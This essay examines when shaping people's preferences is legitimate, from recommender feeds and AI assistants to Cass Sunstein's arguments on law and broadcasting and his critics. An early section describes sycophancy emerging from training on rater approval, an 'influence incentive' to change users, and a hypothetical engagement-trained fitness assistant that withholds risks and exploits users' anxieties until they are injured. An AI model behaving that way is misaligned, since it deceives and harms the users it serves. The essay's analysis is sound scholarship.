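# The legitimacy of AI systems shaping what their users want

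## What it means to shape a preference, and what makes it legitimate

Recommendation feeds and AI assistants affect what people want, as well as what they know and do. A video service that puts one kind of programme at the top of the screen for a year may give a customer a new taste for it. A chatbot that helps someone choose a career may change what that person hopes to get out of work. Such influence is legitimate if whoever exerts it has the right to do so, whether or not the results are good. In the 1980s and 1990s, lawyers and political philosophers debated whether shaping preferences is legitimate, after the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a democracy may shape what its citizens want.

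AI assistants raise the question at a new scale. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users of its assistant, ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), Mediasat's report on a press briefing of 2 December 2026.

### Wanting, believing, and wanting to want

In philosophy and economics, a preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because a person or group holds it, unlike the claim that X is simply better. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, unlike an attitude such as liking comedies, which concerns one thing. It is an evaluation because it concerns value, whereas a belief concerns what is the case. Philosophers often describe this last difference as one of "direction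 of fit". A belief ought to fit the world and is mistaken if it doesn't. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit the desire, so a mismatch doesn't show that anything is wrong with the desire. Evidence alone therefore can't correct a preference the way it can correct a belief.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. This definition includes habits and emotional reactions, which feeds surely act on. Its drawback is that almost any influence then counts as a preference shift. The narrower sense has the advantage of specifying that the ranking would have to change.

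A change in belief can change a preference. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may drop the preference when she drops the belief. In a model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977, each complete way the world might turn out has a fixed value for the person. The value of an option, U(X), is the average value of the outcomes in which X holds, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. When she comes to accept some proposition A, the new value of X is the value that "X and A" had before, so U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X). Her ranking of toothpastes can therefore change while the values she puts on the final outcomes stay the same. But when a person simply tires of one mustard and starts to like another, without learning any new fact, those values themselves have changed.

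The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing without any change in preferences. If they were right, shaping preferences would mostly mean informing or misinforming people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt this. For example, children outgrow their favourite activities, and it would be odd to say that only their beliefs about those activities had changed.

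People also have preferences about their own preferences. Suppose a viewer watches comedies every night but wishes she preferred documentaries. Her first-order preference is for comedies, and her second-order preference is to have a different first-order one. The second-order preference is not necessarily her real one, since it may be faint or come from snobbery. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one, and they add that some people may feel most themselves in the emotional parts of their lives, when they are not reflecting. The viewer may also care about how her preferences change. She might be happy to acquire a taste for documentaries from a friend's suggestions but furious to acquire it through a technique she could not detect.

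Two more terms describe where a preference came from. A preference is endogenous if the laws, markets or systems that ought to serve it helped produce it. The viewer's liking for comedies is endogenous if years of a comedy-heavy home screen helped create it. A preference is adaptive if it has shrunk to fit the options a person has. If the service had never carried documentaries and she had stopped wanting them for that reason, her contentment would be adaptive. The usual image is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour, which gave the philosopher Jon Elster the title for his 1982 essay on where wants come from.

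### Reasons, nudges, manipulation and coercion

The ways of influencing a person differ a good deal in moral standing. At lunch, for example, a colleague gives reasons when she points out that the soup is very salty and that your doctor told you to cut down on salt. A cafeteria manager nudges when he puts the fruit at eye level and the cake on the bottom shelf, which steers your choice without removing any option or changing its price. A host manipulates when she sighs that she spent all morning on the pudding and that you evidently don't care about her. An employer coerces when he threatens to fire anyone who leaves the building to eat.

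A common definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons, but philosophers have not settled on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) compares it with accounts that treat manipulation as trickery and accounts that treat it as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with some ordinary case. The host's guilt trip is visible, and her guest may think hard about it, so it doesn't literally bypass the guest's reasoning. If "bypass" is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, dressing well for a job interview becomes manipulation too. The trickery account explains the guilt trip, because the guest feels more guilt than the situation warrants, but it doesn't explain plain nagging. The pressure account explains nagging but leaves out the quiet lie. The common definition is good enough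 for most cases, though its boundaries are vague.

The liveliest argument has been over where nudging ends and manipulation begins. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Is a surgeon who exploits this manipulating the patient? Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to present the number one way or the other, just as a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot help bumping into other passengers, one of whom is a rival for the job. That does not entitle him to bump the rival out of the door as it closes.

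The reply also applies to software, where people often claim that influence is unavoidable. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper on how AI systems affect the formation of human preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. That seems right, since a feed must show something first. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility for the order by calling it neutral. But this does not make every order permissible, and a company that picks an order because of how it will affect people is closer to Jones than to the other passengers.

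### Where influence enters without anyone intending it

A recommender selects and orders what a user sees from a catalogue far too large to show at once. It uses the user's past behaviour, and that of similar people, to predict how likely the user is to click on, finish, share or buy each item if it appears. It combines these predictions into a score and sorts the items by it. Franklin and colleagues report that commercial services have largely stopped relying on users' ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well, and instead optimise for clicks, purchases or time spent. Suppose the system predicts a 60% chance that the invented viewer will finish a comedy tonight and a 10% chance that she will finish a documentary. It fills the top rows with comedies. She watches one, the system logs it, and tomorrow's predictions favour comedy a little more, based on evidence that the ranking itself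 helped produce. Her taste may also shift towards comedy, since behaviour often gives rise to a preference, even though nobody decided that she should want comedies more.

An AI assistant can come to shape its users' preferences because it is trained on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then show people several of its answers to the same request, ask which is better, and typically train a second model to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. The score reflects what raters approved of when reading the answers, which is related to accuracy and to the user's interest but identical to neither. If raters favour answers that agree with them, training will make the model agree with people more, even though no engineer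 asked for it. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led by researchers at Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) note that an assistant whose objective is to satisfy its user may lead her to think it is more helpful than it is. They also raise the possibility of an influence incentive, where the training objective allows the assistant to score higher by changing the user.

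Several philosophical definitions of manipulation require an intention to influence, which a ranking formula does not have in the ordinary sense. Gabriel and colleagues drop that requirement. On their account, developers may intend the manipulation, but it may also result from a badly specified objective or a design meant to keep people engaged. They imagine a fitness assistant, trained to maximise engagement, that withholds the risks of excessive exercise and plays on its users' worries about their bodies until they injure themselves. This broader definition seems better for judging software, because the injury is just as real if nobody planned it. Companies also study their usage data closely, and a company that has seen the pattern and leaves it in place can no longer claim that the effect was an accident.

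### Change, benefit and right

Any case of this kind raises three questions. Did the system change what the user wants? Is she better off? Did anyone have the right to do it?

Whether a preference has changed is an empirical question, and alarm is a poor guide to the answer. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described advertising as "the manipulation of consumer desire", but Michael Phillips later assembled a large body of evidence to argue that such critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do. Behaviour alone can't settle the question either. If a viewer watches more comedies, she may like them more than she did, or she may just be more tired in the evenings, and her viewing log would look the same. More behavioural data would not be enough to resolve this. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot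 work out both how rational people are and what they prefer from their behaviour alone, without first making normative assumptions.

It is hard to judge whether changing a person's preferences benefits her, because the usual measure of benefit depends on those same preferences. One family of theories holds that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose a year of comedies extinguishes the viewer's wish to be different. More of her preferences are now satisfied than before, and she will say she is content if asked, but her earlier self would have called this a loss. It is unclear which of these judgments should count. A popular answer appeals to what she would prefer after calm reflection with full information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what that is. Theories that measure welfare by happiness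 avoid this problem, but they give little reason to object when people are happy despite deprivation.

Whether shaping a preference is legitimate depends on who does it, by what means, and with whose permission. Deliberate shaping is not always an intrusion. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education, which since Aristotle has aimed to train desire through habit, and to public health campaigns against smoking. But schools and health authorities can claim some public mandate, while a video service has at most an agreement with its users to entertain them.

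Almost any combination of answers is possible. Suppose that the service's staff decide documentaries would do the viewer good and, without telling her, move them a little higher each week. After a year she prefers them and is delighted, and she is better off by both her old standards and her new ones. Yet the staff never asked her and did not know about her wish, so they seem to have granted it by luck rather than with her permission. Now suppose instead that she switches on a setting that promises more documentaries, and the service provides them as promised. She develops an appetite for films about ecological collapse and sleeps badly for months. She is worse off, although the service was entitled to do what it did. Or the service might tell her, falsely, that all her friends have taken up documentaries, and she might ignore this and watch a comedy. The service had no right to try this,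 even though her preferences and welfare did not change.

An action can benefit someone and still wrong them, even when nobody's preferences change. Gabriel and colleagues describe a traveller dying of thirst in the desert who buys water at an extortionate price from a man who has plenty. Both gain from the sale, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage. Conversely, giving someone honest reasons can harm them while fully respecting them. For some choices, even giving good reasons may overstep. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that some decisions, such as whether to become a parent, change a person's values so deeply that she has a right to discover for herself who she will become. Taken strictly, this would forbid much of the advice that friends ordinarily give each other about having children. The argument is stronger against an assistant that gives similar advice to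 millions of people at once.

Benefit can still affect whether someone has a right to interfere with another person's choices. People who interfere often argue that the other person will be better off, and this defence sometimes succeeds, as it does for the parent who hides the sweets. The viewer's case is more interesting because whoever steers her towards documentaries can appeal to something she wants herself. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much steering her wish justifies, and whether it justifies any by someone she never told about it.

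## Sunstein's argument that a democracy may shape what its citizens want (1986–1993)

Between 1986 and 1993, while teaching law at the University of Chicago, Cass Sunstein argued that a democracy need not take its citizens' preferences as given. It may pass laws that go against what people choose as consumers, and some of those laws may properly change what people want. He thought people's political requests could justify much of this, even when their consumer choices differ. A viewer who watches comedies every night, for example, can still vote for a party that promises something better on television. Sunstein made the case in *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986), returned to it in *Republicanism and the Preference Problem* (1990), *Preferences and Politics* (1991) and *Democracy and Shifting Preferences* (1993), and applied it to pollution and recycling in *Endogenous Preferences,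 Environmental Law* (1993).

### The view he opposed

Sunstein argued against what he called subjective welfarism, the idea that a government should find out what people want and satisfy as much of it as it can. The idea comes partly from welfare economics, which he described as "dominated by a conception of welfare based on the satisfaction of existing preferences" (quoted by the political scientist John Ferejohn in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*). Welfare economists usually measure a preference by what a person would pay to satisfy it. Suppose a thousand households would pay an average of £30 each to clean up a river, and the work would cost £20,000. The benefit is £30,000, so by this method the town should clean the river. The analyst need not ask whether the householders know what is in the water, or whether they would value the river more if they had ever been able to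 swim in it.

The American government relied heavily on this method. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which oversees federal regulation, applied cost-benefit analysis to the decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency and other bodies. What people would pay is a crude measure of how much good a policy does them, but Sunstein conceded that no other method was both as plausible and as easy to administer.

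Subjective welfarism also has roots in liberal political philosophy. Citizens disagree about what makes a life good, and liberals such as Ronald Dworkin argued that the state should not take sides. A government that counts preferences without judging them seems to treat the opera lover and the wrestling fan alike. If it decides which preferences deserve to be satisfied, it may impose the tastes of whoever is in office.

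### The market and the forum

Sunstein drew directly on the philosopher Jon Elster, whose *The Market and the Forum* (1986) criticised social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining many people's rankings into one collective ranking. The theory takes the voters, the options and each voter's ranking of them as fixed, and assumes that the options on offer do not affect the rankings. Theorists then work out which rules meet certain conditions, such as never placing X above Y if everybody prefers Y, and never rewarding a voter for misreporting his ranking.

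Elster doubted that anyone could rely so heavily on people's rankings. Voters sometimes do better by misreporting them, as when a supporter of a small party votes for a larger one to keep a third party out. The only rules that never reward this are dictatorship and a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of first choices, so no attractive voting system can guarantee honest ballots. Even an honest ranking may be a poor basis for a decision if the available options produced it. The fox in the fable thinks little of the grapes only because he expects never to get them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

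Elster's larger complaint was that social choice theory treats voting like shopping. A shopper's choice of soup affects mainly the shopper, so others have little reason to object. A vote on taxes or pollution affects other people, who may reasonably object if it comes from spite or blind conformity. Defenders of the theory could reply that the only alternative to counting preferences as they stand is censorship or paternalism, which power-seekers would abuse. In answer, Elster drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that citizens can change one another's preferences through public argument. A man at a town meeting can't easily argue that a bypass should avoid his house just because it is his. He has to offer reasons that concern everybody. At first he may only pretend to care about the common good, but on this view he will come to care about it over time.

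Elster sympathised with the theory but raised seven objections to it. People who have the time and will to take part in politics come disproportionately from privileged groups. Discussion has to stop at some point, usually without unanimity, and then people must vote. Members of a group can reinforce one another's mistakes, or adopt the majority's view out of conformity. People are also good at finding economic theories which imply that the policy that suits them is the only one that serves everyone. Elster concluded that discussion can supplement voting but never replace it, and that its value depends heavily on how institutions are designed.

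He also warned against making it the purpose of politics to improve citizens. Taking part may well educate people, but only if they are trying to decide something. Elster compared the activist who campaigns for the sake of self-respect to a chess player who claims to play for elegance and not to win. If he is right, a government can't sensibly ask people to debate broadcasting policy on the ground that the debate would be good for them.

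Elster wanted preferences to change through argument, which people can answer. Sunstein extended the idea to law in general, including laws that change what people want by changing what they own, what they can buy and what is on television. His claim is much larger, because people may never notice such an influence, let alone argue with it.

### Preferences that the law helped to make

Sunstein replied that the law already exerts this influence. His clearest example is legal rights over the environment. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the level of pollution would be the same whether the law gave a factory the right to pollute or gave its neighbours the right to clean air. The law would determine only who paid. If clean air is worth £100 a year to the neighbours and a filter costs £70 a year, a factory without the right to pollute will buy the filter,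 because that is cheaper than paying the neighbours to put up with smoke. If the factory has the right, the neighbours will pay for the filter, because clean air is worth more to them than the filter costs.

This reasoning works only if the air is worth the same to the neighbours under both rules. Sunstein argued that it often isn't, because people tend to value a thing more once the law has given it to them. Economists call this the endowment effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and not to others. The owners typically wanted about twice as much to part with a mug as the other students would pay to get one. Suppose the neighbours would demand £100 to give up a right to clean air but would pay only £50 to acquire one. The factory would then install its £70 filter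 if the law gave the right to the neighbours, but not if the law gave it to the factory. An official who wants to satisfy the neighbours' preferences has to know which figure to use, but that depends on the rule she chooses.

This makes the usual justification circular. A legislature can't defend the factory's right to pollute by pointing out that the neighbours care little about clean air, if they care little partly because they have never had a right to it. Nor can it find out what they would want without any law, because, as Sunstein observes, every system except anarchy has some initial allocation of rights.

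The argument is sound, but the circularity matters only where the law's influence on preferences is large enough to change the decision. If the filter cost £40, the neighbours would get it under either rule, and if it cost £120 they would get it under neither, so the decision would be clear from their preferences even though the law had influenced them. Economists dispute how large the influence usually is. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared when they gave participants more training and practice.

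Sunstein also questioned what it would mean for officials to respect preferences. Some economists treat a preference as simply a choice, so that a man who throws his newspapers in the bin prefers not to recycle. But then the preference can't explain the choice, which is what most people use the idea for. If a preference is instead a state of mind behind the choice, an official has to pick it out from among the man's whims, drives, aspirations and second-order preferences, which may conflict. Deciding which of these counts as what he wants requires a value judgment, which officials were supposed to be able to avoid under subjective welfarism.

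### Getting what one wants, and being free

Sunstein rejected two claims that a defender of subjective welfarism who accepted all this could still make: that satisfying people's present preferences makes them better off, wherever those preferences came from, and that it at least respects their freedom. Suppose a worker convinces herself that the solvent she handles is harmless, because she could not bear to think otherwise every morning. She wants to keep her job as it is. If nobody interferes, her preference is satisfied, but the solvent ruins her lungs.

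It is also doubtful that leaving her alone respects her freedom. Sunstein argues in *Preferences and Politics* that a person is autonomous only if she decides with a vivid sense of her options, the relevant information, and no unjustified constraints on how her preferences form. Elster likewise held that autonomy depends on how a preference forms, whatever its content. He admitted that he could not define autonomy directly and could only list influences that undermine it, such as conformity, habit, and the craving for novelty.

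Few people choose a career or a spouse with all the relevant information, so falling short of Sunstein's standard can't by itself justify interference. He used the standard to identify situations in which a government has a reason to act, and sorted these into three classes.

### Voting for programmes one does not watch

In the first class, citizens use the law to carry out a collective judgment that differs from their behaviour as consumers. People who watch situation comedies may support public funding for serious broadcasting, people who never visit a national park may vote to protect it, and people who save nothing may support compulsory social insurance. Others support laws against discrimination although they are far from neutral between races or sexes themselves.

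Sunstein agreed that these voters sometimes expect somebody else to pay, but he thought there were better explanations than that or hypocrisy. As citizens, people may pursue aspirations, such as a well-informed country, that no single purchase would advance. They may be thinking of others, such as children who will grow up with whatever is on television. They may be acting on a second-order preference, like a viewer who votes for documentaries because she would like to be someone who watches them. They may also want a rule that binds them on evenings when their resolve is weak, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

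The remaining explanation is that people may be willing to contribute only if everyone else must. Our viewer might gladly pay £20 in tax for a public station but refuse to give it £20 as a gift, because her gift alone would achieve almost nothing and she would feel foolish if her neighbours gave nothing. Her choice in the market would therefore not show her support for a scheme in which everyone pays.

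A subjective welfarist could accept much of this and reply that aspirations and altruistic wishes are preferences too, which people can perhaps express best by voting. Sunstein granted that some of his examples allow this reading, but he thought that politics, when it goes well, also changes what some people want. In political discussion they hear facts and views that they would not meet while shopping, and they have to defend their position to those it would affect. He held that preferences depend on the setting in which people express them, so there may be no single true preference for either voting or shopping to reveal.

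People may also refuse to measure the goods in question on a single scale. Asked how much money would compensate for the loss of a species, someone may reply that this is the wrong way to think about species. Sunstein defended this refusal as reasonable in what he called the most speculative part of his paper on environmental law. The refusal would help explain why people vote for environmental laws that seem extravagant compared with what they would pay.

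How much weight such votes deserve depends on whether discussion produced them. Sunstein acknowledged that a law that emerged from public deliberation is hard to tell apart from one that a well-organised group obtained for its own benefit. For example, he listed the emphasis on "scrubbing" coal among measures that were expensive, helped the environment only moderately and promised large benefits to organised groups. Supporters of such a law will say that it serves the public, so the existence of a statute is weak evidence that citizens reached a considered judgment in its favour.

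### Wants that fit narrow or unjust conditions

Sunstein's second class consists of adaptive preferences, like the fox's. Mary Wollstonecraft had described such preferences in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). When defenders of the existing order pointed to women's apparent contentment with domestic life and small accomplishments, she replied that women's education had given them these tastes. Sunstein drew the general lesson that a preference is a poor defence of an injustice that helped produce it.

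The same thing can happen where nobody has been unjust. Someone who has lived under smog for years may stop minding it, because it is painful to keep wanting what one can't have. If officials then ask what she would pay for clean air, she will name a low figure, and they may conclude that the smog is tolerable. Sunstein thought such adaptation could discredit the preferences that officials use in environmental decisions. He also argued that when a market offers so little variety that people never discover what else they might like, a government may widen the range of experiences open to them. In support, he appealed to John Stuart Mill, who is better known as an opponent of interference.

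Adaptive preferences are hard to recognise from outside. A woman who has chosen to stay at home with her children may have adapted to a lack of alternatives, or she may simply like her life. Elster noted that restriction can also make forbidden things more attractive, so a strong wish for something out of reach is no more reliable a sign of what a person really prefers than indifference to it. Sunstein's argument is therefore much more convincing for measures that add opportunities and information than for measures that remove options. A government that opens a profession to women need not decide whose contentment was genuine, because those who prefer to stay at home can still do so. But if it forbids a way of life because those who lead it must have adapted to it, it has to be right about each of them.

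### Choices that a later self pays for

The third class, which Sunstein calls "intrapersonal collective action problems", covers addiction, some habits and short-sightedness. In an ordinary collective action problem, such as overfishing, each boat gains by catching more, but all of them lose when the fish run out. In an intrapersonal one, the parties are the same person at different times.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an evening of drinking is worth 2 to someone who has never drunk before, and a sober evening is worth 0. Each evening of drinking lowers the value of later drinking evenings by 1, as the pleasure fades, and of later sober evenings by 2, because of withdrawal. After one evening of drinking, another is worth 1 and staying sober is worth −2. After two, the values are 0 and −4. Drinking is the better choice on each evening taken by itself,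 and by a growing margin. Yet ten evenings of drinking add up to −25, while someone who never started would have had 0.

An official who looked only at choices would see someone buying alcohol more and more eagerly and infer that it was doing her more and more good. Sunstein borrowed a darker case from the economist Menahem Yaari, in which traders sell alcohol to an American Indian tribe at a low price because the buyers don't much want it at first. Drinking strengthens the desire, and the traders can then charge enormous sums. Every sale is voluntary and gives the buyers what they want at that moment, but the traders profit from a preference they set out to create, and the buyers end up worse off by their own standards.

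This argument holds only if the person overlooked the later harms or could not act on what she knew. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that some addicts foresee the consequences and judge the addiction worthwhile. If that is true, their later selves have less reason to complain. Sunstein's case is strongest for substances that people would not have started using if fully informed. For these, the law can act before the preference forms, for instance by restricting sales to the young.

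### Limits

Law, markets or upbringing partly shape almost every preference. If this influence, which Sunstein calls endogeneity, were enough to justify overriding a preference, a government could override almost any of them. He wrote that endogeneity alone would be "a license for tyranny". He argued that a government needs a further reason, of the kind his three classes supply, and even then he limited what it may do.

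Sunstein treats some choices as matters of right. A majority that binds itself also binds the people who voted the other way, so a collective judgment can't justify taking away their freedom to speak or to take part in politics. His argument also depends on these freedoms, because without them no one could tell whether the majority had deliberated, and the losing side could not reopen the question.

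Some collective aspirations are objectionable. Many American states once banned interracial marriage, and the majorities in those states may well have regarded the ban as an expression of their highest ideals. Sunstein held that this would do nothing to justify the ban. He therefore could not treat every aspiration as better than the private preferences it overrides. An aspiration, like a private preference, may be the product of unjust conditions, so it needs to be examined.

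A government should also prefer less restrictive means when they are enough. If people underestimate a product's danger, a warning may be enough, and subsidising good programmes intrudes less than banning bad ones. This fits Sunstein's account of autonomy, since information and new options help people form their own preferences, while a ban replaces one constraint with another.

These limits became more important as Sunstein moved the argument from republicanism to liberalism. In the 1990 article he presented it as part of republicanism, the tradition that regards politics as joint deliberation about the common good. Republicans have often wanted the state to cultivate virtue in its citizens. *Preferences and Politics*, a year later, defends much the same position as an account of liberal democracy. It allows the government to correct particular failures in the way preferences form, but not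 to decide in general what sort of people its citizens should be. In 1993 Sunstein wrote that he was now mainly concerned with explaining why environmental laws take the form they do, and that he was extending or qualifying some of his earlier claims about what governments ought to do.

### Broadcasting

Most parts of Sunstein's argument apply to broadcasting. The usual case against regulating it is that viewers already get what they want. If they wanted more news and fewer comedies, stations would supply them, because stations earn more when more people watch. On this view, an official who demands serious programmes puts her own taste above the public's.

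Sunstein answered that what stations have shown viewers partly shapes their tastes. People who have seen little serious television have had little chance to come to like it, so what they watch now doesn't show that the existing schedule is the right one. Some of the same people also support serious broadcasting when they act as citizens. And stations funded by advertising sell audiences to advertisers, whose interests differ from those of viewers.

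The fairness doctrine was the best-known attempt to regulate American broadcasting on such grounds. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American stations, adopted it in 1949. It required each station to give time to controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable hearing. It did not require equal time for each side or tell stations which views to favour. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, a case about a radio station that had carried an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, and that the audience's right to hear a range of views came before the licence holder's right to exclude them.

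The Commission abandoned the doctrine in 1987. It said that the number of outlets had grown and that the doctrine discouraged speech, because a station could avoid complaints by staying away from controversy. It also regarded the doctrine as government interference with broadcasters' freedom. Sunstein objected to the idea that the government had intruded on a free market. A station can broadcast without interference only because the law gives it an exclusive licence to its frequency. The law had already allocated the right to speak on air, much as it allocates the right to clean air between a factory and its neighbours. When the government attaches no duties to the licence, it is still choosing a rule, and it has to defend that rule by its effects.

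The Commission had a serious point about the doctrine's effects. If the doctrine led stations to drop political programmes altogether, it defeated its own purpose, and no argument about the origin of preferences could justify it. Sunstein's reasoning shows that the government was entitled to consider such a rule, but whether this one worked depends on the evidence. His reasoning also left room for alternatives, such as public funding for programmes that advertisers would not support, or a requirement to show educational programmes for children.

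All these measures affect what stations offer, but viewers could still switch from one comedy to another and miss the serious programmes entirely. The measures would change preferences only if enough people watched the new programmes and came to like them. Sunstein thought it likely that at least some would, and he later made a similar case about the internet.

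## Critics ask whose preferences, and by what right (1988–1995)

Few of Sunstein's early critics denied that law helps shape what people want. Thomas Pangle (1990), in *Comments on Cass Sunstein's Republicanism and the Preference Problem*, accepted that preferences are never simply given. Robert Bennett, in his 1994 review essay *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, singled out Sunstein's argument on this point for praise. But if an evening of comedies is no more natural than an evening of documentaries, somebody still has to choose between them, and the critics asked who would choose and why viewers should accept the choice.

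Most of the critics were responding to broader works than the articles on preferences. In *Beyond the Republican Revival* (1988), Sunstein described institutions that would encourage lawmakers to deliberate, and in *The Partial Constitution* (1993), he built his position into a theory of American constitutional law.

### Choosing the virtues

Pangle, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote as a scholar of the Greek authors whom republicans claim as ancestors. He agreed with Sunstein that people often judge their own failings more sternly as citizens than as shoppers, but he thought Sunstein had applied the idea timidly. Plato, Xenophon and Aristotle expected a city to form its citizens' characters. Pangle listed what Sunstein had left out of that tradition: patriotism and early education in it, deference to elders, parental duty, chastity and fidelity in marriage, local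 self-government, the moral value of military service, and religion. Sunstein's examples came from welfare, public health, pollution and broadcasting. Pangle feared that classical thought was turning into a "comforting supplement" to what American academics already wished for.

He dwelt longest on the omission of religion. He doubted that anything else could reliably persuade most people that all human beings are brothers and owe one another duties, and he pointed to the religious language Jefferson, Lincoln and Martin Luther King used about race. He also admitted that Jefferson had elsewhere declared civil rights independent of religious opinions. He thought the American tradition contained both views, which had never been reconciled.

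Pangle was mainly defending the ancients' ideas against a diluted version of them, but his list raises the harder problem of which tastes a government may cultivate. If it may cultivate a taste for serious news, it may presumably cultivate one for soldiering. Anyone who welcomes the first and dislikes the second needs a reason other than his own tastes. David Rivkin, a lawyer who had served in the Reagan and Bush administrations, suspected in *The Partial Constitution or the Sunstein Constitution?* that Sunstein had no such reason. He observed that Sunstein's constitution would protect abortion while letting the government ban almost any pornography and prohibit surrogacy. Rivkin thought each position defensible, but he concluded that Sunstein had picked his positions first and found the arguments afterwards. He also noted that conservatives such as James Q. Wilson wanted to promote virtue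 too, but left the work mainly to families, churches and associations, whereas Sunstein gave it to the national government.

Rivkin's suspicion is weaker than the problem behind it, because the order in which someone reached his conclusions doesn't affect whether they are true. Sunstein had a fair answer to the historical complaint. He said he was looking for a "usable past", which allowed him to take public deliberation from the republicans and leave the rest. Some of what he left out is alarming. Pangle himself stressed that Plato repeatedly recommends "noble lies", including a host of them to regulate sexual behaviour. A government that has to give its citizens public reasons can't use such lies to shape them.

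Sunstein replied that he did not mean to write a list. By 1991 he wanted government only to correct particular failures in how preferences form, and in *The Partial Constitution* he held that the only test of a correct political answer is "agreement among equal citizens". In his view, if citizens talk it over and decide they want national service, they may have it, as long as they respect one another's rights.

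This clears Sunstein of wanting to impose his own tastes, but his case for regulating broadcasting would work just as well for programmes he might dislike. If stations show little about military life, viewers have had little chance to develop an interest in it, as with documentaries. The Constitution's ban on establishing a religion would keep the state from sponsoring prayers on air, but it does not bar patriotic films, so Sunstein would have to accept them if the citizens chose them.

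Rivkin accused Sunstein of discounting public preferences because past government decisions had produced them. This exaggerates Sunstein's position, since he denied that such an origin is enough to discredit a preference. But the same schools, laws and television stations that formed a viewer's taste for comedy also formed her opinions about what the state should pay for. Sunstein therefore can't justify favoring her vote over her viewing choices by saying that the vote has a purer origin. He has to say that it has been better tested, through argument with people who disagree, and that defense depends on what the argument is like.

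### What counts as a good enough reason

Sunstein argues in *The Partial Constitution* that a government must always have a reason for what it does. The reason must concern the public, not only private interests, and an existing arrangement isn't justified merely because it already exists. Bennett, the dean of Northwestern University's law school, objected that Sunstein never says what makes a reason good enough to legitimate anything.

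Bennett found evidence in Sunstein's own conclusions that Sunstein gave weight to existing practice. Sunstein wanted extensive regulation of broadcasters but only "mild regulatory efforts" for newspapers. American law had long treated the two differently, on the theory that broadcasters merely have a licence to use public airwaves. Many commentators thought the distinction unprincipled, and someone who gave no weight to existing practice should have attacked it, but Sunstein did not. Elsewhere he said there was no fundamental difference between fining people who criticise the government and cutting off their welfare benefits. Yet he tentatively defended a 1988 ruling that let the government withhold food stamps from strikers, on the ground that it may keep scarce resources for those in real need. Bennett replied that a civil fine would take money that is just as scarce. Fining strikers and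 withholding their food stamps differ only to someone who already thinks of wages as the striker's own and of food stamps as the government's.

Bennett also did not believe that Sunstein could rule out laws that favour one interest at another's expense. Social security, farm support and the ban on child labour all do this. People approve of some such laws and disapprove of others because of their values, and calling those values "reason" does not make them easier to agree on.

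Bennett thought that the existence of a practice can itself be a reason to keep it. Parents normally have custody of their children unless they abuse them or prove severely unable to care for them. Bennett doubted that anyone had data to show that this rule serves children best. But a society free to change the rule had long accepted it, and he thought that was enough to make it the starting point from which reformers must argue. Sunstein had conceded that people's attachment to what they already hold gives a partial defence of the status quo, but Bennett thought he then ignored this concession. The same reasoning applies to preferences. People choose their friends, train for jobs and move house based on what they want, so a preference may deserve respect now even if a dubious law helped to produce it thirty years ago.

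Sunstein's test does have some content, as his defence of private property shows. He argued that property gives people some independence from the state, which they need if they are to argue with it. He wanted freedom from desperate conditions and rough equality of opportunity for a related purpose, so that citizens would not be dependent. On a generous reading, then, a reason is good if it helps people govern themselves as equals. That standard rules out giving a station licence to the minister's cousin, and it supports strong protection for political speech. It doesn't settle how many hours of news a station should carry, or why it should carry news rather than opera.

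Bennett also saw a problem with how Sunstein usually judged regulations, which was one at a time, by their consequences. Each small intrusion on property might pass that test, while all of them together destroyed the independence that property was supposed to secure. Changes to people's tastes can accumulate in the same way. Moving one documentary up the schedule is trivial, but a few hundred such decisions might leave a viewer with tastes that nobody proposed or defended as a whole.

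Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw had reached a similar verdict in 1988 by asking how Sunstein's theory would help a judge read a statute. *As If Republican Interpretation* discusses the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision. On one common reading, the Court thought a workplace health rule unreasonably expensive and avoided it by adding to the statute a requirement that the risk be "significant". Sunstein approved, because he wanted judges to read laws as if a legislature pursuing the public good had passed them. Judges who do so may overlook the legislature that actually passed the law.

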